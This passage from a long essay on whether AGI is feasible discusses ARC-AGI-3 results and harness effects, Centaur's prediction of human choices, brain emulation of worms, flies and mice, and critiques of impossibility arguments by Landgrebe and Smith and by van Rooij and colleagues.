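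The failure may be partly due to the equipment. Laurente-Ticong reports a separate experiment in which GPT-6 Astra or a related model used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright.

With the original control software, the model succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded in all ten and took 4 minutes. Skill with robots is also improving quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that Anthropic claims its Claude Fable 5.2 can unscrew a bottle cap with a real robot, and that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI".

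This unevenness is evidence that the models are not human-like, but it doesn't show that they will stay bad at the things they are bad at now.

### Predicting what people choose

Other researchers have looked for similarities. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained one of Meta's language models on the records of 160 psychology experiments, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and tasks in which people learn which option pays best.

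Researchers tested Centaur, a language model with extra training on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, on participants whose records it had not seen. Before each choice, it gave a probability to every option. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to participants' actual choices was about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56 per cent for the language model without the extra training. These figures correspond to average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58, where lower is better. Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that differed from those in its training, and its internal activity predicted participants' brain activity better than the original model's did.

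Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied that Centaur does not work as people do. In a memory test, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which is physically impossible for people. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, removed or changed the instructions in some of the experiments, and Centaur sometimes still predicted the original choices better than the specialized models. A person who didn't know the task could not have made those predictions by thinking it through.

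Regularities in the answers probably explain this. If a participant has pressed the left-hand button nine times out of ten, "left" is a good guess for the next press, whatever the buttons do. Centaur may therefore predict people's choices without choosing as they do. It could still be useful to psychologists, because the gap between 0.44 and 0.56 suggests that their own models are missing regularities in behaviour.

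### Comparing models with brains

Similar doubts apply to comparisons with brain activity. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with recordings from people reading or listening to language. They fed the same sentences to a model, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a formula that predicted the brain's response from this activity. Then they tested the formula on sentences they had not used to fit it. For responses to individual sentences, the best models predicted almost all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to predict the brain better, which suggested that brains do something similar.

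Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a problem with how studies of this kind often choose their test sentences. When someone reads a passage in a scanner, the brain responds similarly to neighbouring sentences, partly because they are close together in time. If researchers choose the test sentences at random, they may fit the formula to sentences 4 and 6 and test it on sentence 5. A method that used only the time at which each sentence appeared could then do well, and in the 2024 analysis it beat the language model. When Feghhi and colleagues tested on whole passages that had been left out of the fitting, simple properties such as a sentence's length, its position and the meanings of its individual words accounted for most of what the language model could predict.

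Even a clean correlation between a model's activity and a brain's would not show that the two work the same way. When they process the same sentence, both have to register its length, its words and roughly what it is about, so activity that reflects these things in one will help to predict activity that reflects them in the other. Similarly, the Othello network's internal activity would help to predict where a human player was looking. To show that the workings match, researchers would need to change something in the model, derive an unexpected prediction about people, and find that it holds. Van Rooij and colleagues are harsher and call all such systems "decoys" when people present them as models of the mind.

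### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests something closer to general intelligence. Chollet, who co-founded the organization, designed the ARC-AGI series around his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Players get no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by experiment. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

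The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human standard for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent, and one that takes 5 scores 100 per cent. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, blind trial and error scores close to zero. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before it acts.

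GPT-6 Astra's results of September 2026 depended heavily on the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard conditions, which are the same for every company, let a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under these conditions, and 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own software preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with this software Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the software.

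The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers such software fair if a company developed it for general use and offers it to all its customers, but not if someone built it for the test. At the launch, The Decoder described a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with software that researchers had written by hand, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so the general intelligence in that case came mostly from the programmers.

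The set-up that preserves Astra's reasoning seems fairer for comparing it with people, since the human players didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public as players, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In that set-up, on 96 per cent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it used 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected that people would still use fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

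Astra cost much more than the human participants, though. The organization paid them roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 and covered at most the 110 non-public games, so it cost at least $170 per game.

Astra's notes look surprisingly like a person's working notes. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used them to plan several moves ahead. Lake and colleagues had recommended building the ability to form causal models like these into machines, but Astra apparently acquired that ability through training. However, the notes may describe how Astra works no more accurately than Claude's account of carrying the 1 describes how Claude adds.

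It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July, was Anthropic's first model since the games' format was released, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of this kind, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

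Scores have kept rising since then. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives results for three more models, the last three in this table.

| Model | Standard conditions | With the company's own memory software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
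| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The 38.3 per cent figure comes from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, and the comparable one for those public games under standard conditions was 13.3 per cent. Faisal's figures are less certain than the earlier ones because they come from a small news site's account of ARC Prize's results.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they always respond to the same action in the same way, which is rarely true of the real world. According to Faisal, the organization plans to release a successor in early 2027 that will test whether machines can come up with new ideas.

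## Whether the human brain can be modelled or copied

The systems that learned Go, arithmetic and puzzle games aren't copies of brains, but some neuroscientists want to make one. A working copy of an educated adult's brain should be able to do anything the original could, including remember past events and learn a new job, so it would count as AGI under most definitions. Its makers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that no such copy will ever run on a computer.

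### The argument from complex systems

Slightly simplified, their argument has six steps:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
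5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Step 2 is the necessity premise. Steps 3 to 5 are the difficulty premise in its strongest form, because Landgrebe and Smith claim that the emulation is mathematically impossible. They distinguish this from technical impossibility, which means only that nobody can do a thing with today's technology. Their example is controlled fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. Better technology can make such things possible, and in December 2022 physicists in California got more energy from a fusion target than their lasers had delivered to it, though much less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. A mathematical impossibility is permanent, and Landgrebe and Smith think it rules out machines with the general abilities of a crow as well as those of a person.

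Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if nobody can model it well enough to make predictions reliable enough for technology. A clock with hundreds of parts is complicated but not complex, because a clockmaker can calculate what it will do. Rapaport points out that this makes step 4 true almost by definition, so the argument depends mostly on step 5. To defend step 5, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that the brain can't be usefully modelled, and they rely on several features of complex systems.

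One is that such systems are *non-ergodic*, meaning that averages lose information about them. For example, averaging the speech of a thousand people from different countries would give a language that nobody speaks. By contrast, a thousand rolls of one die give about the same average as one roll of each of a thousand dice, so a gambler can learn what to expect from either.

Complex systems are also *non-Markovian*, which means their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. In snakes and ladders, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the die, but what a woman says to her brother at dinner may depend on a quarrel they had ten years ago. The quarrel can affect her now only because it left some trace, most likely in her brain, so a model that included the trace would need only the present state. The influence of the past is therefore a good reason to think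 a model of a person must be very detailed, but it gives little reason to think such a model is impossible.

The most serious feature is that small errors grow. Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximation of a complex system will fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". Suppose a model starts with an error of one part in a million and the error doubles every second. After 20 seconds it has grown about a millionfold and is as large as the quantity being modelled. Halving the initial error would delay this by only one second.

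Weather forecasters have this problem, and their forecasts for a particular afternoon are of very little use more than about two weeks ahead. But a simulated atmosphere goes on producing plausible weather for simulated centuries, with cold winters and storms that move realistically. Similarly, an emulated brain would soon stop doing exactly what the original person does, just as the person would have acted differently after a worse night's sleep. To be intelligent, it would only have to keep behaving as somebody with that sort of brain might. Climate models mostly stay within sensible limits, but researchers can only find out whether a brain model would by building one.

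Step 3 also requires more than engineers usually need. Landgrebe and Smith include an exact formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another by gravity among their examples of mathematical impossibility. Astronomers instead calculate the force on each planet, work out where each planet will be a short time later, and repeat, which is accurate enough to land a spacecraft on Mars. A brain emulation would work in the same way, repeatedly calculating what each neuron does to its neighbours during a fraction of a millisecond, so nobody would need an equation for the whole brain.

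Landgrebe and Smith think that a mathematics of complex systems would have to go further than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton could have said the same about motion. His main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith mistake the limits of present methods for the limits of mathematics. He also notes that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems contains the statement that "complex systems are algorithmic".

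Rapaport's second reply would apply even if perfect models were impossible. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who are far from perfect. Every model leaves things out, but people also have to ignore details when they think, and a driver who tried to attend to every leaf beside the road would crash. He adds that there is no generic brain, so a perfect emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain, which is not what AGI researchers are trying to do.

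Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make serious mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith could say that machines haven't mastered conversation. But the models do much better than the book would lead a reader to expect, and developers built them without first producing a predictive model of the brain or of conversation.

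The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1989) based a different argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a system F of axioms and mechanical rules of proof is consistent and covers enough arithmetic, there is a true statement G about numbers that F cannot prove. If a mathematician's reasoning were a computer program equivalent to F, the program could not prove G, but she could follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true. Lucas and Penrose conclude that her reasoning is not F, and since F could be any program, that no program can reproduce it. The standard reply is that Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F itself can normally prove that conditional statement. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent, and if F is her own reasoning, she doesn't know this. Good logicians have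 been wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. So she may be a program that cannot establish its own consistency, or one that sometimes contradicts itself.

### What an emulation requires

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews developments since then. Following Sandberg and Bostrom, it distinguishes emulation from simulation by requiring an emulation to match the original's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

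They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write convincing new entries, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or say that it didn't.

Making an emulation takes four steps:

1. **Record the living brain.** Researchers usually give the neurons a protein that glows when a cell is active, and film it through a microscope. They can also use light to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes.
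2. **Map the wiring.** They preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes, which researchers call proofreading. The finished map is a *connectome*.
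3. **Build the model.** Programmers represent the neurons and synapses by equations, take as many of the numbers as they can from the measurements, and run the equations on a computer.
4. **Check it.** They compare the model's activity with recordings they didn't use to build it. They can also connect it to a simulated body, or disable the same neuron in the model and in a living animal.

Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so researchers who want both the wiring and the activity of one animal's neurons have to record the activity first. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with enough detail to tell them apart. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm.

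### The worm

In 1986, after a project of about 15 years, John White and colleagues published the wiring of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The map showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. If a wiring map were enough to emulate a brain, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago. The website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) mentions that sceptics still complain of "no convincing digital worm".

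The most complete attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues presented in 2024. Its detailed models of 136 neurons include 14 types of the channels that let charged particles into and out of cells. These neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. When the researchers removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity changed and the simulated worm moved forward badly.

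Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so this behaviour did not come from the wiring alone. They could check their single-neuron models against electrical measurements for only five neurons, and they assigned properties to the others by grouping neurons with similar jobs. The model also reproduces only one behaviour, whereas real worms learn which smells go with food, look for comfortable temperatures and sleep.

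A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues suggests why the map wasn't enough. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring. Besides signalling through synapses, neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which can affect cells that the neurons aren't directly connected to. Worms have more than 300 neuropeptides, and none of the models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in up to 40 or 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, although both behave normally.

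The slow progress on the worm is good evidence that a connectome isn't a working brain. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because for most of that time researchers lacked the other data emulation needs. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and recordings of about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms date from 2023. That year, Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how each of the worm's neurons responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is a lot for one laboratory but not for a large scientific project.

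Another way to avoid needing these measurements is to train a neural network to predict a worm's brain activity from past recordings. Simeon and colleagues did this in 2024 with data from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation, because the network isn't organized like a worm's nervous system.

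### The fruit fly

An adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. The FlyWire project finished a map of a female's brain in 2024, with more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and colleagues used the map to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons.

Their model is surprisingly simple. Every neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to by roughly

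change = s × n × W

- n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, which comes from the map.
- s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. This depends on the chemical it releases, which another group had predicted from the microscope images.
- W is the effect of a single synapse, and it is the same everywhere in the brain.

Suppose each synapse changes a neuron's voltage by W = 0.3 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. Neuron A connects to it by 12 excitatory synapses, so each time A fires, the voltage rises by 3.6 millivolts. If A fires twice in quick succession, the total is 7.2 and the neuron fires. If neuron B, with 5 inhibitory synapses, fires at the same time, the total drops to 5.7 and the neuron doesn't fire. If the researchers wrongly classed B as excitatory, the total would be 8.7 and the model neuron would fire when the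 real one didn't, even though every synapse on the map was in the right place.

Shiu and colleagues took the threshold and the leak from earlier studies and fitted only W. They chose a value at which strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then predicted the effects of stimulating or silencing other neurons involved in feeding and in grooming the antennae. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent matched the results of experiments on real flies.

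This is the best evidence so far that a wiring map can predict what a brain does. It is also evidence against Landgrebe and Smith, because they class organisms, including flies, as complex systems, and a rough approximation of a fly's brain did not fail. But the tests were fairly easy in one respect, because they measured the immediate response to a stimulus, which gave errors little time to grow, in two circuits that biologists already knew well.

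The model also leaves out gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons. All its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain in which every neuron is active at its normal resting level.

Researchers can fill in some missing numbers if they know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the fly's wiring and trained the remaining numbers, such as how strongly each type of connection acts, until the network could detect movement in clips from an animated film. Although they didn't train it to match recordings of neurons, its neurons came to respond to light, dark and direction much as the corresponding neurons in real flies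 do. The results were much worse when the researchers altered the wiring or mixed up which connections excite and which inhibit. The method requires researchers to state the circuit's task, which they can't yet do for most of the brain.

A simulated body can make a model look more like an emulation than it is. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes rapid turns along the paths of real flies. They trained its controller, an artificial neural network, by imitation and reinforcement learning rather than copying it from a fly's brain.

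### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, then mapped the cubic millimetre of tissue that contained them. The map includes about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses but covers only 0.2 per cent of the brain. By January 2025, people had proofread only about 1,700 of the axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

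Modellers have therefore had to guess most of the mouse's connections. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. They estimated the connections from many experiments and adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. The model reproduced some of the preferences that real neurons have for lines at particular angles. But in 2023 another study found that the model's pattern of electrical currents across the cortex was wrong, and correcting it required changing the connections and adding signals from other areas.

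The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, modelled rat brain tissue. Its largest recent model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The researchers placed synapses where the branches of neighbouring model neurons came close together, then removed some to match the densities measured in real tissue. The model's activity resembled a rat's in several experiments. However, many different combinations of settings can produce similar overall activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model's settings match the rat's.

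Recording the activity of the brain's neurons is a greater difficulty than their number. Researchers have filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, roughly one per cent of its brain, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual signals. Brain tissue also scatters light, so they can distinguish single cells only down to 1 to 1.5 millimetres. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that no foreseeable technology will record all the neurons of even a living mouse at a useful speed.

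They therefore propose that researchers record neural activity in individual worms, fish and flies, map the same animals' nervous systems, and learn a rule for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would then apply the rule to a mammal's brain that they had mapped but never recorded. *Expansion microscopy* could help to identify the molecules. It uses a gel to swell the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and coloured labels to show which proteins are present. Nobody has yet shown that such a rule exists, or that one learned from flies would work for mammals.

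The table shows how much work remains. The last column gives the storage needed for uncompressed images of the tissue at 10-nanometre resolution.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All of it, several times | 4 to 12 terabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | The whole brain | 80 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 per cent | 1 million terabytes |
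| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes |

A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 cubes that are 10 nanometres wide, so mapping a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at that resolution takes 5 × 10^17 cubes. At 2 bytes each, that is 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes, though compression can reduce this by up to 128 times. The largest map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully proofread 104.

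### Money and time

Computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 10^14 calculations a second, which a single modern AI chip can supply, and several times more memory than one chip has. Forecasts of AGI include comparable estimates for the human brain.

Mapping is much more expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, of the cost of a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would add 7 to 21 billion dollars.

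The proofreading estimate is $100 to $300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm project, adjusted for inflation, and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, more than the United States government spends in a year. To bring the total below $10 billion, the cost would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron.

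Between 1986 and 2025 the price halved roughly every five years. At that rate, reaching 12 cents would take nearly ten more halvings, or about 50 years. This is a crude calculation from two projects on very different animals, and mammalian neurons may cost more to trace because they are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish. But software is improving quickly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods make at least ten times fewer of the most important errors, and proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain should now cost about as much as imaging it. If that holds for the whole mouse brain, the total would be closer to half a billion dollars than 7 billion.

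Progress on brain emulation has also been slow partly because little effort has gone into it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. Money hasn't always helped, though. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which took over some of the same goals in 2013, had about a billion euros over a decade. The State of Brain Emulation Report credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

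Some neuroscientists are optimistic again. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report's website, faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, are increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "a matter of when, not if", but probably a few decades away. These forecasts come from people who work on emulation and need funding for it, and Markram's forecast was also confident.

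### How hard copying a brain is

For small brains, the evidence suggests that copying is hard only in the sense that it is slow and expensive. One laboratory's simple model already predicts some of what a fly's brain does, and researchers know roughly which measurements they still need.

Emulating a human brain is infeasible today. It would remain so if the price of mapping stopped falling, or if researchers could not infer how a neuron behaves without recording its activity. The second condition worries me more, because cheaper microscopes and better software wouldn't help with it. Researchers could then have a complete human connectome and still not know how to simulate the brain it came from. Experiments on flies and fish could show within several years whether the inference works in small brains, at a tiny fraction of the cost of mapping a human brain.

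None of this supports the strongest claim, that emulation is impossible in principle. Landgrebe and Smith don't prove it, and the obstacles neuroscientists report are missing measurements, light scattering in tissue, and cost. To test Landgrebe and Smith's argument, an engineer would first need to check whether an imperfect model is good enough, and the fly example suggests that it sometimes is.

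## The claimed proof that machines cannot feasibly learn human cognition

An engineer who wants a machine to behave like a person could ignore the brain and train the machine on examples of human behavior. Language model pretraining already works roughly this way. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can reach AGI with this approach. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they assume that thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do. They argue that no learning method, including those not yet invented, could find that program in a realistic amount of time.

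### Easy to check, hard to solve

A completed sudoku is easy to check, but filling in a large one can take a lot of trial and error. Computer scientists use *NP* for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and *P* for those it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and n is 100. A method that needs n² steps takes a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2^n steps takes about 40 trillion years, and adding one to n doubles the time. Faster computers barely help with such growth, so computer scientists call a problem intractable if every method for solving it needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

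Nobody knows whether all problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. If they all are, P equals NP, and according to Quanta Magazine (2023), it would become easy to solve enormous sudokus, find the best global shipping routes and break today's strongest encryption. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers prove this by *reduction*, which means showing that a method for solving one problem could be used to solve another. For example, anyone who can sort a list can find its smallest number by taking the first entry of the sorted list. If finding the smallest number were hard, sorting would be hard too. Van Rooij and colleagues try to show in the same way that learning human behaviour is at least as hard as a problem already known to be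 intractable.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The thought experiment gives an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, much better conditions than any real engineer has. She can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, with no errors or irrelevant details. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method for free. She also knows that a suitable program exists, possibly one that runs quickly.

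Van Rooij and colleagues call her task *AI-by-Learning*. She has a size limit K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour comes up. She has to find a program A, no more than K bits long, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s. The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set.
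- |B_s| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one that a person might display.
- ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. It must be *non-negligible*, meaning that for large n it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

Suppose a question has 16 possible replies and people would give any of 4. Random replies are suitable 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and d is 2, the required margin above chance is 1/10,000, so a program that scores 25.01 per cent is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with a non-negligible probability δ(n), which could also be 1 in 10,000.

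The size limit K rules out a program that stores an answer for every situation, as Block's lookup table does. If each situation is 100 bits long and each answer is yes or no, the table would need 2^100 bits. A program within a realistic limit has to exploit some regularity in the answers.

The number of possible yes/no rules grows very quickly with the number of bits. Four bits can describe 16 situations, and a rule gives an answer for each, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, rules. Ten bits can describe 1,024 situations, so there are about 1.8 × 10^308 rules. Dr. Ingenia could not try them all, but a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The machine that learned to add from a few sums had infinitely many pairs of weights to choose from, and it used each error to work out which way to adjust them. The theorem is needed to show that no similar shortcut exists here.

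### The reduction

The proof relies on a puzzle called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies examples of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. She promises that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect.** An efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right.
- **Chance.** No program of at most k bits does more than negligibly better than tossing a coin.

The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. This can be hard, though the cases are very different, because the labels can look random even when a short program produced them. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, and van Rooij and colleagues rely on his work for the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance.

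They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. She could use it to solve the puzzle:

1. She gives M the puzzle's examples as if they were human behaviour. The strings are the situations, the labels are the behaviours, and K equals k.
2. M produces a program, which she tests on new examples.
3. She repeats this many times and keeps the program with the best score.
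4. If the best program clearly beats chance, she answers "perfect". Otherwise she answers "chance".

Suppose that in the perfect case M succeeds one time in ten, and its successful programs get 55 per cent of labels right. If she runs M 100 times, the probability that it never succeeds is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. She tests each program on 10,000 new examples. A successful one gets about 5,500 right, while a program that only guesses gets about 5,000 and will hardly ever get more than 5,250. She can therefore tell the two cases apart, and every step is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the *Ingenia theorem*.

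The result depends on the unproven assumption that no fast method, even one that uses randomness and occasionally makes mistakes, can solve every problem in NP. It needs this assumption because Hirahara's reductions in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* involve random choices. This is slightly stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ, but researchers widely believe both. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) considers whether an AI might soon prove that P and NP differ.

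Finding the program is much harder than collecting the data. By a standard result in learning theory, about 7,000 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that any program of up to 1,000 bits that fits them all will be right on at least 90 per cent of new cases. Dr. Ingenia could collect those in an afternoon, but she would then have to search among about 2^1000 programs for one that fits. Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as an astronomical amount of time, but when programs are limited in size and each situation has one right answer, only the time is a problem.

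### The gap in the proof

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to the first step of the reduction. M is supposed to be a method for learning human behaviour, but Dr. Ingenia gives it examples that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy points out that M might fail on these examples and still work very well on human behaviour. Similarly, proving that a man can't break a cipher doesn't prove that he can't predict what his friends will order in a restaurant.

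The confusion comes from using D for two different things. In the informal description, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution a fast process could generate. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves call Perfect-vs-Chance a "somewhat unnatural problem" with no special connection to human cognition. That would not matter if M had to work for every distribution, as the appendix to their paper requires. But then the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast process could generate. Computer scientists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

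Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly reply that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast process can generate, and that human behaviour is one of these if thinking is fast computation. But a fast process can also generate strings of words that no one would ever say, or the output of a *cryptographic hash function*, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to work backwards from. Human behaviour has far more structure than the condition requires. People who play chess follow the rules, and people who talk mostly follow the grammar of their language.

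Guerzhoy shows that the proof doesn't depend on any fact about people. Every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with the right labels for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The conclusion would then be that learning to label the photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it. From 1,000 possible labels, it included the right one among its five best guesses for about 85 per cent of the test photographs.

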